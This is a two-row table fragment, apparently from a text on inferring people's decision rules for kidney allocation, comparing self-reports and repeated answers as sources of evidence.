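| People's own accounts | Little alone, but they suggest rules to test | Yes, for kidney allocation |
| Repeated answers | A fixed set of rules, if the answers change too much | Yes, for kidney allocation |
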